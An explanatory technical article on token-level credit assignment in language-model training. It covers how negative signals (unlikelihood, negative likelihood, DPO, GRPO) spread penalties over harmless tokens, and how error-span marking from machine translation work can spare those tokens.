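# Token-level credit assignment when training language models on bad responses

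## How models are trained on bad responses

Token-level credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each token, or small piece of text, in a language model's response contributed to a verdict on the whole response. It comes up after a model has learned to predict large amounts of text, when developers adjust its behavior, for instance by collecting people's preferences between pairs of answers, or by having the model attempt math problems and checking the results. Much of this adjustment consists of making bad responses less likely. The label "bad" normally covers an entire response, but as Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi point out in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (2024), a text is generally undesirable because of only some of its tokens.

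The mismatch grows with the length of the response. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives typical solution lengths of about 500 tokens for grade-school math and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. Runs by agents that use tools are even longer, averaging about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens in one software-engineering setup. When such a run fails, one wrong tool call early on receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

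Developers could avoid the issue by training only on good responses, but this can reduce performance. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) removed every penalty from an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run on a 1.5-billion-parameter math model, and the model's average performance was 1.3% lower.

### Tokens and log-probabilities

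A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes: a short word, a piece of a longer one, a number, a punctuation mark. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, and one of those tokens becomes the next. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the response, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, and $p_t$ for the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the token actually at position $t$:

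$$p_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The probability of the whole response is the product of these numbers, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t$$

Suppose someone asks a model for 17 × 6 + 5 and it answers "17 × 6 = 102, so 102 + 5 = 108." If every number, sign, word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the answer has thirteen tokens, and only "108" is wrong. If the model gave "108" a probability of 0.2 and each of the others 0.99, the wrong token contributes −1.61 to the answer's log-probability and the other twelve together contribute −0.12. The answer is a negative response, which is a response labeled "bad" that training should make less likely. Its twelve correct tokens are harmless tokens. The answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of all thirteen tokens, so lowering the probability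 of any token, harmless or wrong, lowers the total.

Each term also depends on the tokens before it, so which tokens are at fault is less clear than the example suggests. If the answer had begun "17 × 6 = 104", the continuation "104 + 5 = 109" would be correct arithmetic on a wrong number. Whether "109" then counts as a bad token is a convention that differs between methods.

### Four negative signals

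The simplest way to push a response down is to take ordinary training and reverse its sign. Ordinary training on a good response minimizes $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The negative likelihood loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NL}} = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p_t$$

He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, used this loss to stop chatbots from producing malicious replies or endlessly repeating stock ones. The loss has no lower bound, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, stress that it also penalizes an output without specifying a better one. He and Glass found they had to mix in ordinary training on good replies to keep the model's original performance.

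The unlikelihood loss, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), does have a floor. Applied to every token of a response, it reads

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_t \log(1 - p_t)$$

and it reaches its minimum, zero, when every penalized token has probability zero. The difference shows up at small probabilities. When $p$ drops from 0.5 to 0.01, the unlikelihood loss on that token goes from 0.69 to 0.01 and has almost nothing left to gain. The negative likelihood loss goes from −0.69 to −4.6 and can keep falling forever.

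Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains on pairs: a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ to the same prompt. It compares the model with a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ through the quantity $\hat r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, where $\beta$ is a constant that controls how far the model may drift. With $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the loss on one pair is

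$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y^+) - \hat r(y^-)\big)$$

This does not look like a sum over tokens, but its effect on the rejected response is one. Wang and colleagues rewrite DPO as a positive half and a negative half, and at any given training step the negative half acts like

$$\omega \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) = \omega \sum_t \log p_t, \qquad \omega = \beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y^-) - \hat r(y^+)\big)$$

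with $\omega$ held constant for that step. The number $\omega$ is large when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round and shrinks once it has the order right. At the very start the model equals its reference copy, both $\hat r$ values are zero, and $\omega$ is $\beta/2$. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight can make the model degenerate.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics. The model writes a group of responses to one question, a checker or reward model scores each, and the score $r_i$ of response $i$ becomes an advantage, a signed number that says how strongly to reinforce or suppress it:

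$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

A response that scores below its group's average gets a negative advantage, and the update is then, to a good approximation, a step toward minimizing $\frac{|A_i|}{T}\sum_t \log p_t$. The size of the penalty depends on how the rest of the group scores. In a group of eight with two wrong answers, scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.73. If six of the eight are wrong, each wrong answer gets −0.58. A wrong answer to the easier question therefore gets three times the penalty of a wrong answer to the harder one.

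### One coefficient for every token

All four signals fit one form:

$$\mathcal{L}^-(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, \ell(p_t)$$

Here $\ell$ is a function that decreases as the token becomes less likely, and $w_t \ge 0$ is the coefficient at position $t$. *DeepSeekMath* uses a similar quantity, the "gradient coefficient", to describe supervised training, DPO and GRPO in a single framework.

| Signal | $\ell(p_t)$ | $w_t$ when the label covers the whole response |
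|---|---|---|
| Negative likelihood loss | $\log p_t$ | 1 |
| Unlikelihood loss | $-\log(1 - p_t)$ | 1 |
| Rejected half of DPO | $\log p_t$ | $\omega$, one number per pair |
| Negative advantage in GRPO | $\log p_t$ | $\lvert A_i\rvert / T$, one number per response |

Each entry in the last column is the same for every token in a response, so the penalty is uniform. In the arithmetic example, "17", "so" and "108" all get the same coefficient. Uniform penalties are the norm. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* that most advantage estimates for language models apply to the whole sequence rather than to individual tokens.

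Tokens with equal coefficients can still change in probability by different amounts. The slope of $-\log(1-p_t)$ is steepest where the model is most confident. GRPO also multiplies each token's term by the ratio between its current probability and its probability at sampling time, and clips that ratio, so the penalty on a token stops once its probability has fallen far enough. *DeepSeekMath* adds a term that ties the model to a reference copy, and this too varies by token. All of these adjustments depend on the model's probabilities, not on whether a token is wrong. Deng and colleagues leave the clipping and the reference term out of their analysis, arguing that GRPO trains on nearly fresh samples, where the ratio stays close to 1.

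### Fixed data and fresh samples

Offline negative data is a fixed set of bad responses collected before training begins. The responses may come from people, another model or an earlier version of the same model. On-policy data consists of responses the current model has just written, called rollouts. The original DPO is offline because Rafailov and colleagues sample pairs of responses, have people label them, then train on the resulting dataset. GRPO is on-policy. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a "semi-online" DPO that falls between the two, in which the model that writes the responses receives the newest parameters only after a set number of training steps.

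*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes offline from online training by whether the dataset is fixed, and off-policy from on-policy training by whether the current model wrote the responses. For bad responses, the two distinctions mostly coincide, because training moves the model away from the responses in a fixed dataset until they no longer resemble its own output.

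The source of the data affects how errors can be located. People can go through a fixed dataset once and mark the mistakes, but rollouts are too numerous to mark by hand. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question, with a pool of around 144,000 questions, and marking at that scale has to be automated.

When the data is fixed, training keeps pushing down responses that the model has already almost stopped producing. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns that the gradients from incorrect responses can grow as their probability shrinks, possibly until the model collapses. Wang and colleagues also found that penalties play different roles in offline DPO and GRPO. In offline DPO, they acted more like a regularizer early on. They helped steer the model toward its final answers only later, and only on prompts from outside the training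 distribution. In GRPO, they mostly offset the positive updates, which may keep the model exploring. A result about selective penalties in one setting is therefore weak evidence about the other.

Bad responses from a capable model are often mostly right. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) trained on fixed negative responses from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, and about 35% of those it selected were nearly correct.

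### From chosen tokens to whole responses

Unlikelihood training did not begin with bad responses at all. Welleck and colleagues wanted to cure language models of repeating themselves, and their loss penalizes a set of "negative candidates" $\mathcal{C}^t$ chosen separately at each position:

$$-\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}^t} \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(c \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

The token-level version penalizes tokens that have already appeared in the preceding text, apart from the correct next token. In the sequence-level version, the model writes a continuation, and training penalizes only tokens that belong to a repeated run of words. Training with both versions cut the share of repeated four-word runs in the model's continuations from 44% to 6%, compared with 0.6% in human text. Because the errors were repetitions, a simple rule could locate them. Welleck and colleagues also tried penalizing tokens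 chosen at random, which helped, but less than using the rule.

A label on a whole response doesn't identify which tokens made it bad. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied the unlikelihood loss to chatbot replies that contradict something said earlier. Contradictions are harder to locate by rule than repeated phrases, so they penalized every token in the contradictory reply. He and Glass, whose work Welleck and colleagues cite as related to their own, had also penalized whole replies, and found that words frequent in the malicious replies sometimes became improbable in ordinary text. They therefore exempted a short list of these words from the penalty, so that in "i hate you" only "hate" is penalized.

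### Masks, weights and error locators

That exemption list is a token mask, which sets $m_t$ to 1 for tokens the loss applies to and 0 for the rest, so a uniform coefficient $w$ becomes $w_t = w\,m_t$. A mask can apply the loss only inside an error span, a run of consecutive tokens marked as wrong. A token weight is a graded version of the mask, a number that scales the loss or the advantage at one token. Li and colleagues used token weights in 2019 for a different fault, the overuse of common words, and penalized a word more when the gap between the model's use of it and people's was larger. In one example from *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026), a response wrongly lists "Tap water" as the precipitation of a tropical rainforest, and the word "water" gets a higher weight, so training lowers its probability more.

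The error locator is whatever marks the bad tokens. It can be a person, a rule, a classifier, a reward model or another language model acting as judge. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes one method that uses a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step, to find the first incorrect step of a failed rollout. The paper's own method uses changes in the model's intermediate answers instead, so it needs no second model.

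Under the strict definition in Zhang's survey, a locator should measure the difference in expected reward between keeping a token and replacing it with a stated alternative, with everything before it held the same. In the arithmetic example, replacing "108" with "107" raises the reward from 0 to 1, while replacing "so" with "and" doesn't change it. Reward models and judges only approximate this difference, and Zhang treats them as proxies until someone has calibrated them against it.

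Methods differ in who locates the error and in how they treat marked and unmarked tokens. A marked token may get any of the four signals, at full strength or scaled. An unmarked token may get no signal, a weaker penalty, or ordinary positive training, as in the combined losses that Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi discuss, which lower the probability of the marked tokens and raise that of all the others.

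A locator can mark a harmless token as bad (a false mark) or leave a bad token unmarked (a missed error). Some developers accept any number of false marks to rule out missed errors. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, weights the tokens of good responses individually but applies the full penalty to every token of a bad one.

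## What a uniform penalty does to harmless tokens

How much a uniform penalty lowers each token's probability depends on the loss and on how probable the token already was. Other responses in the same batch can cancel part of the penalty.

### The push on a single token

Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. With $z_k$ for the logit of token $k$,

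$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

When the logit $z_y$ of the penalized token rises slightly, that token's probability $p$ rises at the rate $p(1-p)$. The slopes of the two basic losses follow from the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_y}\log p = \frac{1}{p}\,p(1-p) = 1-p$$

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_y}\big[-\log(1-p)\big] = \frac{1}{1-p}\,p(1-p) = p$$

Training moves the logit against the slope, so the negative likelihood loss pushes the token's logit down with strength $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, and the unlikelihood loss pushes it down with strength $p$. Welleck and colleagues derive the unlikelihood push as part of a gradient that also includes ordinary training. DPO's term for the rejected response and GRPO's terms with negative advantages both use $\log p$, so they push the logit down with strength $1-p$ times their coefficient.

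Suppose a model answers a question with "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The capital is Canberra, so "Sydney" is the only bad token. The table lists a plausible probability for each token and the token's share of the total push.

| Token | Probability | Share under unlikelihood | Share under negative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.6 | 11% | 29% |
| capital | 0.9 | 16% | 7% |
| of | 0.99 | 18% | 1% |
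| Australia | 0.98 | 17% | 1% |
| is | 0.97 | 17% | 2% |
| Sydney | 0.3 | 5% | 51% |
| . | 0.9 | 16% | 7% |

Under unlikelihood, the pushes add up to 5.64, and "Sydney" gets 0.3 of that, about 5%. The other 95% falls on harmless tokens, most heavily on those the model gives the highest probability. Under negative likelihood, the pushes add up to 1.36, and "Sydney" gets 0.7, about 51%. The largest share of the rest falls on "The", because other opening words were also likely.

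So the negative likelihood loss partly locates the error, provided the model was unsure of its mistake. Neither loss locates an error the model made confidently. If the model had given "Sydney" a probability of 0.95, the word would receive only 7% of the push under negative likelihood and 15% under unlikelihood.

Negative likelihood pushes hard on fewer harmless tokens than unlikelihood at the start, but its push on a token, $1-p$, grows as the token's probability $p$ falls over repeated steps. The unlikelihood push is $p$, so it shrinks. If training lowers the probability of "The" from 0.6 to 0.1, the push strengthens from 0.4 to 0.9 under negative likelihood and weakens from 0.6 to 0.1 under unlikelihood.

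### How the push spreads

The same parameters produce the logits at every position of every response, so a penalty at one position changes predictions elsewhere. The last layer of the model shows the pattern most simply. There, each logit is the inner product of a hidden state $h$, a vector that encodes the text so far, and a vector belonging to the token. Suppose a small training step applies the $\log p$ penalty, with coefficient $w$ and learning rate $\eta$, to the token at position $B$. Through the last layer's token vectors, the log-probability of the token at position $A$ then changes by about

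$$\Delta \log p_A \approx -\eta\, w\, \langle h_A, h_B\rangle\, \langle e_A - \pi_A,\; e_B - \pi_B\rangle$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the list of probabilities the model assigned to each possible token at position $A$, and $e_A$ is a list with 1 for the token actually there and 0 for all others. Their difference is the prediction error. The penalty has the most effect on other positions whose hidden state and prediction error are both similar to those at the penalized position. A theorem by Deng and colleagues sums products of this kind over every pair of tokens from a correct and an incorrect response. The larger the sum, the less the correct response gains from training.

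The wrong answer, "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and the right one, "The capital of Australia is Canberra", are identical until the last word, so the hidden state after "is" is the same in both. Lowering the probability of "Sydney" there raises the probability of "Canberra", because the two prediction errors point in roughly opposite directions. Lowering the probability of "capital" in the wrong answer lowers it by exactly the same amount in the right answer, because both are the same prediction. The side effect is less predictable for a right answer with different wording, such as "Australia's capital is Canberra", because the contexts are only similar.

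### Shared openings

If right and wrong answers start the same way, the right answers may protect the opening. Whether they do depends on the method.

In DPO they protect it completely. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the gradient as a sum over tokens in which every token of both responses has the same scalar in front. In the notation used earlier, that is

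$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\omega\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t}) - \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\Big]$$

Until the two responses diverge, each term in the first sum equals the matching term in the second, so they cancel. *TAB-PO* (2026), a paper on generating structured data, points out that if the model's confidence in a shared token is too low, DPO gives no signal to raise it.

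The cancellation ends at the first token where the two responses differ, even if the text becomes identical again. In structured output, the same bracket or field name can follow different earlier text in each response, so its terms may not cancel. *TAB-PO* concludes that part of DPO's update can go to punctuation that doesn't affect whether the answer is correct. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyzes pairs that differ in a single token. DPO works as intended when that token is the last one. If it falls in the middle, one step will probably lower the log-probability of both the chosen and rejected responses, under an assumption about how the model's predictions in the two contexts relate.

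In GRPO, the advantages in a group sum to zero, so the updates to an opening shared by every response cancel out if each token carries its response's full advantage. The original GRPO divides the advantage by the response's length, so the updates don't cancel when lengths differ. For example, if a correct response has 100 tokens and an advantage of +1, and a wrong one has 200 tokens and an advantage of −1, each token of their shared opening receives $1/100 - 1/200 = +0.005$, which slightly reinforces it. If the lengths are swapped, each token receives −0.005 and is slightly discouraged.

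Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO without the per-response division is equivalent to scoring each stretch of a shared opening by the mean reward of the responses that contain it. GRPO therefore does some credit assignment without any added mechanism. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six, all but 12 of 6,700 groups contained an opening that some responses shared and others lacked.

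Averaging across responses can still penalize a good opening. In one of their examples, three of six responses begin with the same three tokens. One of the three earns the top reward of 1, the other two earn 0, and the remaining responses in the group earn 0.5 each. The opening averages 0.33 against a group mean of 0.42, so GRPO makes it less likely, even though the best response depends on it. The effect is multiplied by three because three responses share the opening. If an opening appears only in failed responses, no successful response offsets the penalty.

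Sullivan and Koller tested this on a toy task in which GPT-2, a small early language model, chooses left or right four times. In one version, a single path received a reward of 1, every other path with the same first move received −1, and the rest received 0.7. After training with standard GRPO, the best path made up 0% of the model's output, averaged over five runs, although the model had produced it early in training. It made up 75% when they divided each token's term by the number of responses sharing that token. They designed the task to trigger this failure, so the result is weak evidence of how often it happens in real training. The task also shows that a harmless token may not be worth choosing yet. The first move was part of the best path, but while the model still chose almost at random afterwards, it led to a lower average reward than the other first move.

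When a loss uses only negative responses, there are no positive responses to offset the penalty on harmless tokens. Each time "The capital of Australia is" appears before a wrong city, the loss penalizes every token in the phrase. A GRPO group in which every response fails does not penalize these tokens, because all the advantages are zero and the group produces no update.

### How much of a bad response is harmless

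The best direct count of tokens in errors comes from translation. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, 2024) uses about 59,000 machine translations in which professional translators marked every error span. On average, 11.0% of the tokens in an English-to-German translation lay inside an error span, and 13.6% in a Chinese-to-English one. With average lengths of 39 and 40 tokens, that is roughly four or five tokens per translation. The share varies widely, with a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points for both language pairs. Some of the translations contain no errors, so the share within flawed translations alone is probably higher. Some tokens inside an error span may also be harmless.

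In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 failed math rollouts collected during training. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first mistake, and this valid prefix made up 34% of the steps on average. That is a much lower share of harmless material than in the translations, but the counts aren't directly comparable. Translators mark each error separately, so correct words after an error still count, whereas Liu and colleagues stop counting at the first mistake and leave out any sound arithmetic done later on a wrong number.

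They also tested whether the valid prefixes were useful. They sampled 32 answers to each of the 30 questions in AIME25, a high school math competition, cut each failed answer at its first mistake, and sampled 32 continuations from each prefix. On eight questions, all the original answers had failed but at least one continuation was correct. The comparison favors the prefixes because each question got up to 1,024 more attempts (32 continuations from each of up to 32 prefixes), and more attempts from scratch might also have solved some of the eight. Still, the result shows that the model could reach correct answers from some of the prefixes, and some methods train on such prefixes directly.

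In *CreditFilter*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of token at a given position changed a model's chance of answering a math problem correctly. They branched the model's answers at chosen positions, tried several next tokens, and finished each branch to see whether it reached the right answer. In wrong answers, the 20% of tokens where the model was least certain accounted for 63% of the variation in the chance of success, and the other 80% accounted for 37%.

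### What happens to correct responses

Deng and colleagues measured how much the penalties on wrong answers cost the right ones. They used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, sampled eight answers to each math question, and kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. For each question they reset the model to its starting point, made a single GRPO update, and recorded the average change in log-probability of the $N^+$ correct answers:

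$$\Delta(x) = \frac{1}{N^+}\sum_{i=1}^{N^+}\big[\log \pi_{\theta'}(y_i^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_{\theta}(y_i^+ \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the parameters before and after the update. They then repeated the test with every negative advantage set to zero.

The likelihood of the correct answers rose substantially more without the penalties, several times more on many questions. With the penalties, one model's correct answers to a sizeable share of questions became less likely after an update that was supposed to reinforce them. Such a fall, or a much smaller rise than without the penalties, is called likelihood displacement. Deng and colleagues found that on the questions with the smallest gains, the wrong answers were either nearly right or right but in the wrong format.

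That fits the idea that the damage spreads between similar contexts. They tested this by ranking the questions by the similarity sum from their theorem. In one model, the ten questions with the highest sums included five of the ten with the smallest gains, compared with fewer than two expected by chance. In another model, they included six of the ten, compared with about two expected by chance.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen math model, the correct answers to some questions gained more likelihood with the penalties than without them. Even where the sampled correct answers gained less, that does not by itself show that the penalties made the model worse, because the test covers only one update and training without penalties raises the likelihood of those answers almost by construction.

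*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, reports more serious trouble in models trained to answer factual questions by querying a search engine and reading the results. All four models trained with plain GRPO, at 3 and 7 billion parameters, collapsed within 300 steps, with rewards falling to zero. In the run studied most closely, the probability of correct responses stalled, then declined slowly from about step 60 to step 120 while rewards were still rising. After that it dropped sharply and the gradients exploded. In tests at steps 120 to 140, a single update lowered the probability of correct responses on more than half of the questions.

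Many of the actions GRPO penalized in these runs were good. By step 140, about 60% of the failed responses began with a correct search, meaning one that retrieved the same documents as a search in a successful response. The probability of the first action fell faster than the probability of the second, and late in training the model began to produce nonsense in the first action.

Deng, Li and colleagues prevented the collapse in all four models by adding a loss that switches on when an action in a response with a non-negative advantage becomes less likely. This is good evidence that the falling probabilities drive the collapse. It is weaker evidence that penalties on harmless tokens cause the fall, because the added loss blocks a fall from any cause. The paper also points to search results, which are unlike the model's own writing and make it less confident in the text it generates after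 them.

### The case for the uniform penalty

The main argument for a uniform penalty is that, under the right conditions, it is correct on average. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the expected reward $J(\theta)$. If the model writes the responses itself, then

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[(R - b)\sum_t \nabla \log p_t\Big]$$

where $R$ is the reward for the whole response and $b$ is a baseline fixed in advance, such as the average reward so far. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) states this as a standard lemma. The factor $R - b$ is the same for every token, so this is a uniform signal, and its average is exactly the gradient that training wants. GRPO only approximates it, since dividing by the standard deviation and by length changes how much each question and response counts.

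The logits show why harmless tokens survive. A $\log p$ penalty lowers the token it lands on by $1-p$, and it also raises every alternative token in proportion to that alternative's own probability. Take "The" at 0.6 again, and suppose the opening word has no effect on whether the answer is right. In 60% of responses the model opens with "The", and a penalty pushes its logit down by 0.4. In the other 40% it opens with something else, and the penalty pushes the logit of "The" up by 0.6. The average is

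$$0.6 \times (-0.4) + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0$$

The same holds with the signs reversed when the response is good. It does not hold for the unlikelihood loss. With only two possible tokens, penalizing both equally under that loss moves the logit of a token with probability $p$ by $1 - 2p$ on average, which pushes the model toward giving both tokens equal probability.

Zhao and colleagues give the general version. Let a token's credit be the change it makes in the probability of success:

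$$\delta_t = Q(s_t, y_t) - V_t$$

Here $V_t$ is the chance of success given the text so far, $s_t$, and $Q(s_t, y_t)$ is that chance after the model adds token $y_t$. A token's credit averages zero given the preceding text, and the credits along a response add up to $R - V_1$, the reward minus the chance of success at the start. When training multiplies a token's gradient by this total, the other tokens' credit averages out, leaving only the token's own.

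A uniform penalty adds noise to the updates of harmless tokens. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits each token's update into its own signal and a remainder that comes from every other token. This remainder is the noise, and it can be very large. If the model solves a question half the time, the reward has a variance of 0.25, which by Zhao and colleagues' result equals the expected sum of the variances of the tokens' credits. Spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, that gives each token's credit a variance of 0.00025, a thousandth of the variance of the reward that multiplies its gradient. Averaging removes the noise, but it takes many samples. Updates that are right on average can still make training unstable over hundreds of large, noisy steps, as happened with the search agents.

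Selective methods reduce the noise but introduce bias. *ARCA* (2026) writes the weighted update as $(R-b)\sum_t w_t \nabla \log p_t$, which is generally not the gradient of the expected reward unless all the weights are equal. If $w_t$ depends only on the text before position $t$, a token that doesn't affect the reward still gets no push on average, and the model just learns faster at some positions than at others. If $w_t$ depends on which token the model chose, the updates to a harmless token like "The" no longer cancel on average, and an error locator that keeps marking the same harmless word will keep lowering its probability.

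*ResT* (2025), a method for training models to use tools, weights tokens by the model's uncertainty and claims that this keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. Uncertainty at a position depends only on the preceding text, so the claim holds in the weaker sense that the weighted updates don't make irrelevant tokens more or less likely on average. However, the weighted sum of token gradients generally points in a different direction from the original gradient.

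A biased update can also work better. Zhao and colleagues gave more weight to the tokens where the model was least certain. Over three runs, their method scored 7.7 to 10.5 percentage points higher on three math tests than a variant of GRPO with uniform weights. It trained on about twice as many tokens, but it still scored higher when they compared the two at equal token counts.

The other argument for uniform penalties is that when Deng and colleagues removed every penalty, the average score over five math tests dropped from 41.14 to 39.84. This gap is fragile because one of the tests has just 30 problems, and a single problem there accounts for about half of the difference. On another test, the model trained without penalties did slightly better. The result also supports negative training in general more than uniform penalties, and Deng and colleagues' own remedy keeps the penalties except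 on selected tokens.

Some recent methods keep the full penalty on purpose. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* keeps it to suppress every part of a disfavored response. Zhao and colleagues switch back to uniform weights when the model becomes very uncertain overall. They suspect that many of the uncertain tokens are then interchangeable wording, so uncertainty is no longer a useful guide to which tokens matter. Their scores dropped by 1 to 4 points without this fallback.

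### Why the defense fails for fixed data

The averaging argument holds only if the model writes the responses itself. In a fixed set of bad responses, how often "The" appears doesn't depend on the probability the model now gives it. If every response in the set opens with "The", no other opening token is penalized, so nothing pushes "The" back up. It gets a push of −0.4 on the first pass and larger downward pushes on later passes as its probability falls. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the push is a bias and doesn't average out.

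Good responses in the dataset can offset the penalty on harmless tokens, but only where they overlap with the bad ones. DPO guarantees this only for the opening tokens that the two responses share. *InfoPO* (2025) argues that as the rejected response nears zero probability, its gradient becomes extremely large and lowers the probability of the chosen response through the tokens they have in common. This growth is limited because the gradient on a token's logit can't exceed that token's coefficient, and DPO's weight $\omega$ shrinks as the gap between the responses widens. But a long rejected response can have hundreds of tokens close to that maximum at once.

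Zhang and colleagues tested whole-response penalties on fixed translation data. They fine-tuned a model on translations from other systems and on human reference translations, then scored its output with automatic quality measures. On one measure, where lower is better, ordinary training on all the translations, including those with errors, scored 3.16 for English to German. Applying an unlikelihood penalty to every translation that contained an error, instead of training on it normally, also scored 3.16. Discarding the flawed translations scored 2.95. For Chinese to English, the three scores were close, at 4.09, 3.99 and 4.00 in the same order.

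This version of the penalty was weak, however, because it applied the unlikelihood loss to the probability $P$ of the whole translation, which multiplies each token's push by $P/(1-P)$. For a 39-token translation in which each token has a probability of 0.9, that factor is about 0.017.

DPO doesn't have this weakness, but it did worse. From English to German it scored 3.56, behind ordinary training on the same data. From Chinese to English it was slightly ahead of ordinary training on the first measure, at 4.06, but on the second, where higher is better, it scored only 0.11 against 0.27.

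## Penalizing only the marked error spans

The most direct way to spare harmless tokens is to have someone mark the wrong words and apply the negative loss only to those words. The idea comes from machine translation, where companies have long paid people to check and correct machine output.

### Marks made by hand

Early work simulated the error marks by comparing machine translations with human ones. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) ran the first study with people, *Correct Me If You Can*. Ten participants, mostly students of translation or interpreting, reviewed machine translations of English TED talks into German. They clicked on the incorrect words in some sentences and corrected the text in others.

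Kreutzer and colleagues then trained the model further on 1,042 marked sentences, maximizing

$$\sum_t \delta_t \log p_t$$

with $\delta_t = -0.5$ for a marked token and $0.5$ for an unmarked one. Marked tokens therefore get the negative likelihood loss at half strength, and unmarked tokens get ordinary training at half strength. The table gives the results as translation edit rates, roughly the number of edits per 100 words that would turn a translation into a human reference. Lower is better.

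| Training signal | Edit rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 58.6 |
| Random marks | 58.1 |
| One weight for the whole sentence, based on the share of marked words | 57.6 |
| Human marks, marked words ignored | 57.5 |
| Human marks, marked words penalized | 57.4 |
| Full corrections | 57.4 |

Human marks helped more than random ones, but the random version marked half of all tokens, more than the participants did, so the two differed in how many tokens were marked as well as which ones. Giving every token in a sentence the same weight was only 0.2 points worse than using the marks, so in this small experiment, knowing which sentences were bad helped almost as much as knowing which words were. Penalizing the marked words gained just 0.1 points over ignoring them.

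Annotators also cannot mark missing words. For example, the model translated "He killed 63 percent of the Hazara population" as "Er starb 63 Prozent der Bevölkerung Hazara". An annotator can mark "starb" ("died") but not the preposition missing after "Bevölkerung". Participants asked for a way to flag missing words and wrong word order. A better interface would only partly solve this, because a missing word has no token to penalize.

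### Marks from a corrected text

If a corrected version of the text exists, a program can mark the errors by comparing the two. *Enhancing Supervised Learning with Contrastive Markings in Neural Machine Translation Training* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2023) compares the model's translation of each training sentence with the reference and finds the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both in the same order. Every other token in the model's translation counts as wrong.

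One of their examples is "To remove the highlighting, unmark the menu entry." The model translated this as "Um die Hervorhebung zu entfernen, markieren Sie den Menüeintrag", while the reference has "auszuschalten" for "zu entfernen", "deaktivieren" for "markieren" and "diesen" for "den". The comparison marks five tokens as errors. Two of them make up "markieren", a real error that tells the user to mark the entry. The other three, "zu", "entfernen" and "den", are falsely marked, because they are a good translation of "to remove" and "the".

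Training on these marks together with the references still helped a little. On TED talks, it lowered the edit rate from 48.2 with the references alone to 47.8. On Wikipedia sentences, where the references were human corrections of a machine translation, the rate fell from 31.3 to 30.7. Berger and colleagues expected marks to be most useful when people had corrected the model's own output, since a difference between the output and the reference is then more likely to be an error. To get closer to that situation, they first trained the model to imitate the system whose translations the editors had corrected. The marks then lowered the edit rate from 30.8 to 30.4, only the same drop as on the TED talks.

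Berger and colleagues recomputed the marks after every pass through the data. In preliminary runs where they computed the marks only once, the translations improved at first and then got worse, as one would expect from a negative likelihood loss on fixed data.

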